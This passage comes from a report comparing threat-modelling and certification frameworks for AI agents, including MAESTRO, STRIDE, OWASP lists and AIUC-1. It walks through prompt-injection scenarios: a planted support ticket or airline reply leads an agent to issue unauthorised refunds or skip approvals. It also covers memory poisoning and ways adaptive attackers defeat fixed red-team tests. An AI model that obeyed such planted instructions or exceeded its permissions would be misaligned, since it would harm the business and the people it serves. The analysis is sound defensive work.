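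Leath and Huang found a comparable route in the code of an assistant they describe as representative. The assistant could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. In the most revealing chain, a user's message went to the model, and the model's output went straight to the tools without a permission check. The assistant also saved its conversations, so one successful injection could affect later sessions. This is good evidence that the code left the route open, but TITO analyses code and doesn't attack the running agent, so the scan can't measure how often the model would follow a malicious instruction.

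### Where STRIDE is enough

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, compares MAESTRO with STRIDE using an agent that books flights for a company's employees. In the simplest version, the agent only retrieves approved vendors and travel profiles from an internal database. It makes no decisions and contacts no outside service. STRIDE is sufficient for this version. It covers threats such as someone impersonating an employee (spoofing), altering a profile (tampering) or using the agent to see data they shouldn't (information disclosure).

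Bishop Fox observes that replacing this agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. An assessor can use the same comparison to decide whether a system needs MAESTRO. *00 - Overview*, the opening page of the community playbook, similarly calls MAESTRO overkill for a simple call to a model without tools, memory or autonomy.

In the more capable version, the agent buys tickets from outside vendors and uses the company's approval system. Bishop Fox finds that text planted in a vendor's file could lead the agent to conclude that it already has approval (Layer 2), and that an airline's reply could contain an instruction to skip the approval steps (Layer 7). The agent might also book flights for the wrong San Jose, or for the right dates in a later year because they are cheaper.

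STRIDE might catch some of these threats. The airline's reply is a form of tampering that leads to elevation of privilege, and an analyst who knew that language models can follow instructions in the text they read could find it under either heading. The wrong San Jose is harder to place, because there is no attacker and the agent stays within its permissions. Bishop Fox did not apply STRIDE to the more capable version, so the comparison doesn't show how many threats STRIDE would have missed. It does suggest the layers help an analyst think of places to look.

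STRIDE can also add to MAESTRO, because its diagrams normally show the people and systems involved and the trust boundaries between parts that deserve different levels of trust. When Bishop Fox added these to its analysis of the flight agent, it found an employee who writes the date in another country's format and a vendor that moves part of the fare into fees so that its ticket looks cheapest. Bishop Fox advises using both methods and treating the agent as a possible insider threat. The shop could sensibly draw the STRIDE diagram first, then use MAESTRO's layers wherever the model's output decides what happens next.

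### The network-monitoring study

Few studies have followed a MAESTRO analysis with attacks on a working system. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) of Texas Tech University did so in *Securing Agentic AI*. They built an agent that captures network traffic, uses a language model to look for attacks, and reports to a live dashboard. The agent also keeps a history of past incidents, which it uses to decide how long to record traffic when something looks wrong.

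They identified ten threats and assigned each to a layer. To rank them, they rated each threat's likelihood, impact and exploitability from 1 to 3 and multiplied the ratings. Resource exhaustion came first with the maximum score of 27. Corruption of the agent's stored knowledge tied for last with 9, because they rated it hard to exploit. They then tested these two threats.

To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second, in five rounds. The time between dashboard updates grew from the normal 7 to 8 seconds to more than 13 seconds. In one passage they write that it grew "about 13 times", but this conflicts with their other figures and is probably a slip. The attack therefore seems to have slowed the agent by a factor of a little under two, well short of disabling it.

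To test the threat of corrupted knowledge, they manually added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that the network was under heavy threat and recorded traffic for longer than its usual time, which was 34 seconds in one example. The larger recordings slowed detection and used more memory and processing power. Zambare and colleagues describe the attack as low in effort and high in impact, which is hard to reconcile with their low exploitability rating. One could defend the rating because the attacker first needs permission to change the file. But if they had rated exploitability as high, the threat would have scored 27 and tied for first place.

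The history-file attack supports MAESTRO better than the traffic flood does because it shows a chain across layers. It began in stored data (Layer 2), distorted a decision in the agent's framework (Layer 3) and exhausted the machine's resources (Layer 4). STRIDE's six categories already include denial of service, which covers the flood, and tampering, which covers the edited file. An analyst using STRIDE could probably have found both starting points, though perhaps not the chain across layers.

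The study shows that people can use MAESTRO to choose attacks that work on one prototype, but not that it finds more threats than another method, because nobody analysed the same agent without it. Zambare and colleagues tested only two of the ten threats, leaving out the manipulation of the model's reasoning, which had scored 18. They also proposed defences such as isolating the agent's memory, but did not repeat the attacks with those defences in place. They acknowledge that they tested the system on a single machine and that some of the agent's decisions follow simple fixed rules, so the results may not apply to more autonomous agents.

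### OWASP's guide for systems with several agents

MAESTRO's threat lists give little detail about agents that work together. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published on 23 April, helps fill this gap. It applies the threats in an earlier OWASP catalogue to systems of several agents, using MAESTRO's layers to organise the analysis. Assessors can take consistent threat names from the catalogue and use the layers to work out where to look for each threat. A week later, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) applied the same layers to a protocol for messages between agents.

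The community playbook, based on OWASP's guide, expands Huang's six steps into ten phases. It also explains why more agents bring more risk. Each agent may have its own passwords and keys, and the others may trust an agent that has been compromised. When several agents contribute to a decision, it can be very hard to tell which one introduced an error. If the shop added a fraud-checking agent, for example, an assessor would need to know whether the support agent could forge the fraud checker's approval and whether the logs would show which agent had sent it.

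OWASP's guide works through an agent that reimburses employees' expenses, ElizaOS (a framework for autonomous agents), and MCP. *10 - Case Studies*, the playbook's summary of these cases, describes them as plausible scenarios, not accounts of real incidents. They are useful as templates but are not evidence that the threats are common.

Assessors of a single agent can skip much of this. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* recommends leaving out the threats between agents, concentrating on Layers 1, 3, 4 and 6, and then checking a few patterns that cross layers. In one such pattern, a model's false output enters the RAG store and leads the agent to misuse a tool. This shorter method saves time, but the shop should also assess Layer 2, because the planted ticket does its damage from the document store.

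### Version 2 and its ten layers

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June, expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. It also adds cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management, which enforce what the CSA calls a "Trust Control Plane", a central set of controls over the whole agent system. The aim is to design security in from the start instead of adding it after deployment.

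The new version does not appear to be final. The CSA's website still tagged it "Open Peer Review" in September 2026, so the layers could change. An assessor halfway through a seven-layer model has little reason to start again, but a company that plans to maintain its threat model for years should prepare for the change.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), a companion paper on the architecture behind version 2, names the domains and the layers in each. The CSA's summaries don't match the old layers to the new ones, so the matches in this table are inferred from the names and are provisional.

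| Domain in version 2 | New layers | Closest layers in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge | 1–3 | Foundation Models (1), Data Operations (2), Deployment and Infrastructure (4) |
| Agency, Environment, and Execution | 4–7 | Agent Frameworks (3), Agent Ecosystem (7) |
| Governance and Accountability | 8–10 | Evaluation and Observability (5), Security and Compliance (6) |

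If these matches are right, most of the new detail concerns how an agent acts, where two layers become four. An assessor would then have to divide the old findings for Layers 3 and 7 among those four layers. For instance, the shop's refund tool and chat window might no longer share a layer.

Updating an old model to version 2 takes more than renumbering its findings. Layer 4 used to mean infrastructure, but in version 2 it falls in the domain that covers the agent's actions. Every layer code therefore needs a version number, just as OWASP's risk codes need a year. The assessor should also check whether the old model covers identity well enough, since the original version of MAESTRO treats attacks on an agent's identity as one of 13 threats in Layer 7. Finally, the assessor has to repeat the cross-layer step, which is longer with ten layers than with seven. Examining every pair of layers would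 mean considering 45 pairs instead of 21.

### Whether two teams would find the same threats

No published trial appears to have compared the MAESTRO threat models that separate teams produce for the same agent. Indirect evidence suggests that the teams would often disagree.

Different assessors using MAESTRO would probably put the same threat in different layers. Huang lists tool misuse under Layer 7, the single-agent guide puts it in Layer 3, and Leath and Huang place the agent's use of tools in Layer 4. Bishop Fox assigns an agent with excessive permissions to Layer 6 in one example and Layer 4 in another. Zambare and colleagues list their ten threats in two tables, which give different main layers for four of the threats.

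This matters little if everyone finds the threat and someone fixes it, but it can cause problems when a company gives each layer to a different team, because each team may assume that another is dealing with the refund tool. Aviv and colleagues avoided some of the confusion by writing down a rule. They used Layer 1 only when a threat depended on the model's behaviour, and they classified changes to tool descriptions by what the attacker altered. Any team can adopt such a rule before it starts.

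A disagreement about which threats exist would be more serious. The closest evidence comes from STRIDE, an older method with only six threat categories. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined a system one element at a time with teams that examined the interactions between elements. The first approach produced an average of 5.33 correct threats and 11.25 false ones, and the second produced 5.90 correct and 9.50 false. In both groups, more than 60% of the reported threats were wrong. The result may not carry over to MAESTRO, but MAESTRO lists 50 threats and has looser instructions, so it probably wouldn't give much more consistent results.

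The evidence is better for rating threats that someone has already found. Aviv and colleagues asked eight experts to rate threats independently, and report a 92.5% match with the researchers' own severity bands. This is encouraging for AIVSS, although the study used version 0.5, which has a simpler formula. We can infer little about MAESTRO from it, because the experts were given the threats and didn't have to find them. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which presents a related method for generative AI, acknowledges that its scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and leaves a study with several assessors for future work.

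A company can estimate how many threats it has missed by having two analysts model the same system separately. Suppose they model the shop's agent, and one finds 12 genuine threats and the other 10, with six in common. Together they have found 16. A standard method for estimating a population's size from two overlapping samples puts the total at 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, which suggests that about four threats remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all threats are equally easy to find, and analysts tend to notice the same obvious ones. Even so, a small overlap is a clear sign that the model is incomplete.

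### When to stop, and what to test

MAESTRO has no rule for when an analysis is complete. Each new tool or data source creates more combinations to examine, and the list of recommended fixes can grow faster than the list of threats. TITO produced 204 recommendations for the assistant with nine threats, or about 23 for each. Leath and Huang suggest starting with the measures that address the most threats, and in their example better protection of stored data addressed nearly half of them. Counting threats does not measure how much damage each could do, so the count should not be the only basis for setting priorities.

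The playbook's *Quickstart* instead limits a first threat model to 30 minutes, with ten for the main threats and five each for business context, layers, trust boundaries and mitigations. This is a reasonable way to begin, but the analysis may still be incomplete when the time runs out.

A more informative way to limit the work is to trace every source of text to every tool that could do serious harm. If the shop's agent reads five kinds of text (chat messages, emails, old tickets, courier replies and saved notes) and has three dangerous tools (refunds, outgoing email and changes to customer records), there are 15 routes. The team can examine them in a few days and show which ones it has covered. It would still need a separate check for threats that don't begin with text, such as a stolen payment key.

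MAESTRO also provides no tests or pass mark. A team could complete the analysis and planning without attacking the agent. Two companies could truthfully say they "used MAESTRO" even if one spent half an hour on it and the other a month. A buyer who receives such a claim should ask for the threat model, its date and version, and the test results for the most serious threats.

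## AIUC-1: certifying an agent by audit and repeated testing

Threat modelling helps the team that does it, but outsiders can't easily judge how well the team did it. AIUC designed AIUC-1 for such outsiders. An accredited auditor reviews a company's controls, AIUC attacks the agent and repeats the attacks every three months, and the company gets a certificate to show its customers. Suppose the online shop had bought its support agent from a software supplier instead of building it, and the supplier offered an AIUC-1 certificate. The shop would have to decide what it could conclude from the certificate about how the agent handles refunds, planted tickets and customers' addresses.

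### Six domains and 51 requirements

A requirement in AIUC-1 is a goal that the certified company has to meet, and a control is a specific measure, with evidence, that meets it. The latest release, dated 15 July 2026, has 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC sent the text of this release to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, the same month, along with comments on the board's draft guidance on AI. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

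| Domain | Active requirements | One of them | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and Privacy | 8 | A003, limit the agent's access to data | The agent can open only the order under discussion |
| B. Security | 10 | B001, third-party testing of adversarial robustness | Outsiders try to trick the agent into paying them |
| C. Safety | 12 | C004, prevent out-of-scope outputs | The agent declines to give medical advice |
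| D. Reliability | 4 | D003, restrict unsafe tool calls | The payment software rejects refunds above a cap |
| E. Accountability | 15 | E015, log the system's activity | Staff can reconstruct what led to each refund |
| F. Society | 2 | F002, prevent catastrophic misuse | The model's developer has tested whether it helps people make weapons |

The domain names can mislead a security team into reading only domain B (Security). The team would then miss D003, which probably does the most to protect the shop's money but is listed under Reliability, and A008, which covers leaked passwords and keys but is listed under Data and Privacy.

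The total of 51 has also referred to different sets of requirements. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) gave that total in March, but it included two requirements that AIUC had just merged into others. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which lists the January version, has 49 entries. The July text has 53 numbered entries, two of which AIUC marks as retired. The two new requirements are probably A008 and B010, on security flaws in code that an agent writes, because each has the last number in its domain and the total without them is 49.

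Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing on Amazon's software marketplace, gives 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls for AIUC-1. That count seems to predate the July release, so the current total is probably a little over 130. AIUC keeps the official list in an online registry, which also marks the mandatory controls.

AIUC also describes some whole requirements as optional, such as C007 (flag high-risk outputs for human review) and C009 (let users stop or correct the agent). Within a requirement, the July text separates "shoulds" from "mays", and the mays appear to be the supplemental controls. Under D003, a company should restrict the agent to approved tools, enforce transaction limits and log every tool call, but having a person confirm sensitive actions is only a may. The supplier's agent could therefore be certified and still pay out £900 without anyone's approval, if its transaction limit allowed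 it. A shop that wants a person to approve large refunds has to check for that control specifically.

### One requirement in detail

B001 requires a programme that tests how well the agent withstands hostile inputs, including prompt injection. The first three columns of the table summarise AIUC's text, and the last gives hypothetical evidence from the shop's supplier.

| Control | Level | AIUC's examples | Possible evidence |
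|---|---|---|---|
| A classification of the attacks to consider | Should | Use a published scheme from NIST and match it to the system's design and uses | A list that includes instructions planted in old support tickets |
| Adversarial tests at least every quarter | Should | Red teaming, prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and simulated malicious tool calls | A dated report with attempts and successes for each kind of attack |
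| Secure records of the tests | Should | Record cases, methods and outcomes, and restrict who can read them | The report itself and a list of the people with access |
| A process for repairs | Should | Give each finding an owner and a deadline that reflects its severity | A record of the new refund rule, who built it and how the retest went |
| Links to other security testing | May | Add AI test cases to ordinary penetration tests | A shared test plan |

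The classification of attacks deserves the closest reading because it determines what the testers look for. If the supplier's list leaves out old tickets, thousands of tests could miss the attack that would cost the shop money. AIUC offers NIST's 2023 scheme as an example, although its source list for the FSB cites the March 2025 edition. A supplier that follows the example literally may start from an outdated list.

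The published text of B001 sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum attack success rate. The notes to the podcast *AIUC-1: The First Compliance Framework for AI Agents*, whose guests were AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of the audit firm Schellman, claim that an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. That implies a threshold somewhere in the testing. A buyer should ask what it was, since an agent that paid the attacker in 9 of 200 trials might pass under one threshold and fail under another.

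Five other requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. They cover harmful outputs (C010), out-of-scope outputs (C011), risks specific to the customer (C012), hallucinations (D002) and tool calls (D004). The planted-ticket attack would be relevant to both B001 and D004. If the model follows the hidden instruction but the payment software rejects the refund, the agent has done badly on B001 and well on D004. The shop would care much more about the D004 result, so it needs to see the two separately.

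AIUC recommends establishing what an agent did from records of the text it retrieved, the tools it called, the permissions it used and the approvals it received. It advises against relying on the model's account of its reasoning, because that account may not match the steps the model took. For a similar reason, the shop's tester read the payment log instead of the agent's reply.

### From scoping to renewal

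The order of some steps can vary, but the process works roughly as follows.

1. The company and its auditor define the system under assessment. AIUC decides which requirements apply from the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment. B010, for example, would presumably not apply to a support agent that never writes code.
2. The company compares its existing controls with the requirements. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, recommends this gap assessment as the practical first step.
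3. The auditor examines the controls. BSI, the British standards company, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to Sensiba, auditors also have to review production code, configuration and logs.
4. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts.
5. The company repairs what the auditor and the testers found, and the testers try again.
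6. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.
7. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.
8. After twelve months, the auditor reviews the controls again and the company renews the certificate.

Because of steps 4 and 6, phrases such as "certified by Schellman" are imprecise. Schellman (2026), which became the first authorised auditor in February, says that it collects evidence, writes the report and gives guidance on certification, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate. A certificate is usually the independent auditor's own statement, but here AIUC, which publishes the standard, makes the decision, and the auditor supplies much of the evidence.

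AIUC also decides who may audit. A new firm first gets provisional accreditation, then performs a "witness audit", in which AIUC watches it assess a real customer. Watching an audit is a better check than reading the firm's application, although one audit is a small sample. Sensiba's witness audit was of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, and Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). It lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other firms involved.

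If the supplier replaced the underlying model a week after a quarterly retest, the shop could depend for nearly three months on a version of the agent that no outsider had tested. Two requirements partly cover this gap. E004 requires the supplier to decide in advance which changes need formal approval, such as one that shifts evaluation results by 10%. C002 requires internal tests, which the supplier would run itself, before such a change goes live. AIUC advises banks to reassess a system whenever its model, prompts, tools, memory or permissions change, and the shop could write the same triggers into its contract. It should also ask what happens to the certificate if the agent fails a retest.

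UiPath, which sells software for automating business processes, was certified against AIUC-1 in March 2026. UiPath says the certification covers its Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot products. Outside evaluators tested them in more than 2,000 scenarios, and Schellman carried out the audit. Schellman had also audited UiPath for its earlier certification against ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. UiPath had helped to shape AIUC-1 as a founding technical contributor.

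UiPath's announcement omits the number of successful attacks, the model versions, the standard's release number and the split of the 2,000 scenarios among the three products. Press releases seldom include such details, and a customer can ask for the audit report, which runs to about 100 pages according to the podcast notes. But the shop couldn't learn from the announcement alone whether anyone had tested an agent with a refund tool against a planted document.

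Customers of platforms such as UiPath's may add their own data, tools and permissions, so they need to know which protections the platform provides and which they have to build. AIUC-1 has a control for documenting that division (E017.3), but it is optional.

### Why the version and the scope matter

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC clarified existing requirements in January and added controls for voice agents. For example, AIUC now asks companies to tell callers at the start of a call that they are talking to an AI. A008 and B010 address agents that write code or hold users' passwords. In A008, AIUC asks companies to look for passwords and keys in what users type, keep them out of generated code, and store them securely.

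The July text also covers connections between agents and other software, often through optional controls. Under B008, companies should authenticate connections to MCP servers. They may also give each agent a verifiable identity (A003) and check approved MCP tools for later changes (B006). If someone compromised the courier's MCP server and added hidden instructions to its tool descriptions, the B006 check could reveal the change, but the supplier could omit that check and still qualify.

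A certificate issued in March therefore can't show that the company met requirements that AIUC added in July. The quarterly retests since then may have covered some of them, but the buyer would have to ask. The quarterly schedule implies another release around October 2026, so anyone reading a certificate from the end of the year should check AIUC's public changelog.

Scope can matter even more than version. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", which lets the seller decide what counts as one and which agent to submit. By July AIUC was referring to a published scoping method, and it proposed definitions of an agent and an agentic system for the FSB's glossary. This may answer part of the objection, but the seller still chooses which product to submit and has reason to choose the one most likely to pass.

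Suppose the supplier certified its support agent with a chat window, a returns policy and a refund limit of £50. The shop then connected the agent to old tickets, incoming email and the courier, and raised the limit to £900. The certificate would be genuine, but nobody would have tested whether an attacker could reach the agent through those three connections, and the possible loss on each refund would be 18 times as large. AIUC accepts the general point, and asked the FSB to tell banks that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

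The kind of evidence behind a certificate also varies by domain. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy controls in Safety and Society. The July text supports this for Society, where the only "should" for each of the two requirements is the underlying model developer's test results. The warning is less persuasive for Safety, because C010, C011 and C012 require quarterly outside tests. A buyer could reasonably spend less time on the Safety paperwork than on those three test reports.

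### What a clean test result proves

If an agent resists all 2,000 attacks, a statistician can still estimate how high the attack success rate *p* might be. The earlier formula for the chance that *n* independent tests all miss a flaw, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is set equal to 5% and solved for *p*, with *n* = 2,000.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 2,000 attacks, the upper bound is 0.15%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of all 2,000 attacks failing would be below 5%.

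The next table shows what to expect if the true success rate equalled this bound and an attacker made 1,000 attempts.

| Attacks tested, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | Almost certain |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 14% |

Whether 0.15% is good enough depends on how much damage each successful attack could do. A thousand hostile emails would produce 1.5 wrongful refunds on average, so the shop would lose about £75 with a refund limit of £50, or about £1,350 with a limit of £900. If one success could expose every customer's address, even 0.015% might be too high.

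The 3 ÷ *n* rule applies only when no attack succeeds. One success in 2,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.24%, and five raise it to about 0.53%. A buyer therefore needs both the number of successes and the number of tests, but UiPath published only the number of tests.

Dividing the tests among different risks also weakens the result for each one. Suppose a supplier's 2,000 scenarios covered ten kinds of failure equally, from offensive language to unauthorised refunds. Each kind would have 200 tests, so even if the agent passed them all, the upper bound on its rate of unauthorised refunds would be 1.5%. The 0.15% bound would apply only to the average across all ten kinds, which is of little use to a shop concerned about one of them.

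Tests are often less independent than the formula assumes. A tester can produce 2,000 prompts by writing 20 basic attacks and rewording each 100 times. If an agent that resists one wording nearly always resists the others, the 2,000 prompts reveal little more than 20 separate attacks would. The bound is 0.15% for 2,000 independent tests and about 14% for 20, so the correct bound would lie between the two, depending on how alike the rewordings are. A report that lists the basic attacks separately lets readers judge how independent the tests were.

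An attacker who adapts is a more serious problem, because the calculation holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. If only ten of 10,000 possible wordings of the planted ticket work, but those ten work every time, a randomly chosen wording succeeds 0.1% of the time, and 2,000 random tests would miss all ten about 14% of the time. An attacker who finds one of the ten can keep using it with a 100% success rate. Attackers can also study each refusal and change the next attempt instead of searching at random.

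Published research on prompt injection has repeatedly found that defences which stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks often failed once researchers designed new attacks around them. Running more fixed attacks would lower the calculated bound without addressing this problem. It would be more informative to give skilled testers several days, knowledge of the defences and permission to adjust their attacks, and then report how long they took to succeed. B001 lists structured red teaming among its examples, so a supplier can do this within AIUC-1, but a count of scenarios doesn't show whether the supplier did.

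Retests help when the testers use new attacks. If they mostly repeat old ones, the supplier can tune the agent to pass them, and the results will improve faster than the agent's security does. Repeating old attacks still helps detect when a change to the model or prompt has broken a protection.

The tests are still useful because they quickly expose agents that fail common attacks, as many weak products probably would. For serious losses, though, the shop should give more weight to an auditor's evidence that fixed limits, such as the refund rule in the payment software, are in place. AIUC-1 provides for both kinds of evidence, and the evidence under D003 may be more useful for judging the risk to the shop's money than a clean result under B001.

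### The dispute over who runs the standard

Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* values AIUC, a private company, at $57.4 million after its July 2025 seed funding, led by the investor NFDG. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that the company has raised $40 million but doesn't specify whether that was one round or the total.

The arc42 site, a reference on software quality, titles its entry on AIUC-1 "(attempt of an) AI agent standard" and warns that a single small company drives it. It calls ISO 42001 "much more 'official'". That is true, but the two cover different things. ISO 42001 applies to how an organisation manages AI, so a company could hold that certificate without anyone having attacked its agent. The entry also notes that ISO keeps the details of its standard behind a paywall, whereas AIUC publishes its requirements and a history of changes. This lets outsiders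 criticise AIUC-1 in detail.

Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC sells the insurance while also filling so many roles in certification. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and the ratings were often too generous. He also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. The auditors also have a conflict, since the company being audited chooses its auditor and may prefer one that promises a quick and easy process.

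AIUC's supporters answer that an insurer pays for its mistakes. According to the podcast notes, AIUC ties certification to insurance through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, which gives the tester "skin in the game". Neely argues that an underwriter who prices jailbreaks and data leaks will discipline companies faster than any framework document. If AIUC does bear the losses, the comparison with credit ratings is weaker, because the rating agencies did not have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond failed.

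How well the answer works depends on who pays the claims. Companies that sell insurance often pass most of the risk to other insurers. If AIUC kept 5% of each loss, a £1 million claim would cost it £50,000, which it might recover from a few new customers. If it kept half, a carelessly issued certificate could cost it £500,000. The incentive also applies only to agents whose owners buy the insurance. Even then, a leak that embarrassed the shop's customers but led to no claim would cost AIUC no money, though it could damage its reputation.

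AIUC earns money when it certifies an agent, while a large claim may take years to arrive. A young company that needs to grow has a reason to give the income more weight than the possible claim. The insurance argument is therefore somewhat persuasive, but it would be much stronger if AIUC published how much of the risk it keeps.

Even if AIUC's incentives were perfect, an attack that its testers have overlooked could work against many certified agents, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate. AIUC warned the FSB that dependence on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The shop could reduce this risk by hiring a different firm to attack its configuration.

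AIUC is more cautious in that submission than in its marketing. It told the FSB that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, that certification does not guarantee safety, and that a bank should be free to use an equivalent method. Two months earlier, when Fieldguide (2026) announced a certificate for its auditing agents, Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Fieldguide's software also supports AIUC-1 audits, so a certified company sells a tool to the auditors who carry out the certification. An auditor who uses the tool should disclose it, although the arrangement doesn't show that anyone acted improperly.

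Many of the standard's advocates have some connection to it. Resilient Cyber, which praises AIUC-1 for its testable requirements, discloses that its author has joined the consortium of security leaders behind the standard. Schellman reported that the consortium had more than 60 members in February 2026, and Sensiba later reported more than 250. Large buyers have good reason to want a strict standard, so their involvement is mildly reassuring, though it would be more so if they could overrule AIUC.

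On 19 October 2026, Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported a partnership between AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combined assurance for AI agents. The partnership weakens the criticism that AIUC-1 rests on one start-up's authority, but it doesn't yet separate the roles that Zeltser objects to. Two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba still described AIUC as both the accrediting body and the company that conducts the technical evaluations.

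Companies continue to seek the certificate. BlackLine announced in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). UiPath and Fieldguide had each already claimed to be first in a category of their own. These announcements show that suppliers see commercial value in the certificate, but they are not evidence that certified agents suffer fewer attacks. AIUC could provide some evidence by publishing how many applicants fail, how many certificates it withdraws after a retest, and how often certified agents lead to insurance claims.

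## Where the frameworks overlap and where they diverge

The shop's assessor may have findings under OWASP codes, attack paths made of ATLAS techniques, a threat model sorted by MAESTRO layer and a supplier's AIUC-1 certificate. To combine them, the assessor has to work out which entries concern the same problem. Several organisations publish crosswalks, tables that map the entries of one framework to those of another. These tables are easy to misread because each framework has a different kind of entry.

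### Four different units

The four frameworks can describe different aspects of the same attack. OWASP categorizes the risk, ATLAS identifies the attacker's technique, MAESTRO locates the affected layer of the system, and AIUC-1 specifies controls that are tested through simulated attacks. A single OWASP risk can involve many techniques and layers, so a control that blocks one technique at one layer may leave the system exposed to the same risk elsewhere.

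Indirect prompt injection shows the same pattern. The table lists the main entries that apply to the planted ticket, an old support ticket whose text leads the agent to refund the attacker's order.

| Framework and version | Entry | Its part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10, August 2026 | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection | The model follows text inside the ticket |
| | LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency | The agent has permission to refund any order |
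| OWASP Agentic Top 10, December 2025 | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | A question about a parcel turns into a payment to a stranger |
| | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A permitted refund tool does harm |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | The attacker's instruction arrives in a stored document |
| | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | The instruction makes the agent call the refund tool |
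| MAESTRO, first version | Layer 2, Data Operations | The document store accepts and returns the ticket |
| | Layer 7, Agent Ecosystem | The public form lets the attacker in, and the payment service pays |
| AIUC-1, July 2026 | B001, third-party testing of adversarial robustness | Outside testers try to inject instructions |
| | D003, restrict unsafe tool calls | The payment software enforces limits |
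| | D004, third-party testing of tool calls | Outside testers try to cause a wrongful refund |

The full MAESTRO trace of this attack passed through six of the seven layers. Someone mapping it to a single layer could justify choosing Layer 7 (where the text enters), Layer 2 (where it is stored) or Layer 1 (where the model follows it). The choice is harder because Huang's layer lists have no entry called prompt injection.

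The mapping isn't one-to-one in the other direction either. OWASP's LLM01:2026 covers direct injection, indirect injection, instructions hidden in images and cases where an honest customer confuses the model by accident. ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for the first two and no entry for the accidental case, because every ATLAS technique needs an adversary. AIUC-1's D003 applies to the planted ticket, but also to an agent that pays the same claim twice after a software error. The relationship is therefore many-to-many, and a table with one entry per cell omits most of it.

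OWASP's own lists also overlap. The online guide *Framework Mapping and Comparison* compares 30 entries from three of these lists. It explains an overlap as one underlying weakness that takes different forms in a plain language-model application, an agent or an MCP connection. The shop therefore has one problem to fix even if its tester files the planted ticket under three codes.

### The published crosswalks

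OWASP's crosswalk of 25 May 2026 maps the Agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1 to each other. A supplier preparing for certification can start from a requirement and find the related agent risks, while a team that already uses the OWASP list can start from a risk and look up the controls. OWASP also identifies eight priority areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or wider requirements. Its summary of the crosswalk highlights five themes among them: agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, supply-chain attestation and schema controls.

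The August edition of the LLM Top 10 has a broader mapping. The 2025 edition linked to other frameworks under each risk, and OWASP replaced those links with a single appendix that covers nine frameworks at fixed versions. Invicti lists three from MITRE (ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalogue of software weakness types), two from NIST (the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile, AI 600-1), three from OWASP itself (the Agentic Top 10, a list of data security risks and AIVSS) and one from the Cloud Security Alliance (the AI Controls Matrix).

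Using fixed versions keeps the mapping accurate, because each code in the appendix always refers to the text the mappers read. But the appendix also goes out of date as techniques are added. ATLAS gained 35 in the eight months to May 2026. At that rate, a year-old appendix would lack about 50 techniques, although growth appears to have paused in July.

Neither MAESTRO nor AIUC-1 is among the nine, so an assessor who wants to get from an LLM risk to an AIUC-1 requirement might go through the Agentic Top 10, using the appendix for the first step and the May crosswalk for the second. This route is less reliable than either table alone. If 80% of the links in each table were sound and the errors were unrelated, only 64% of the two-step routes would have two sound links. Even when both links are sound, the risk and the requirement may not be related. For example, Improper Output Handling is related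 to prompt injection because an injected instruction can make the agent write a malicious image link, and prompt injection is related to B001. But a B001 test could easily miss how the shop's website displays images.

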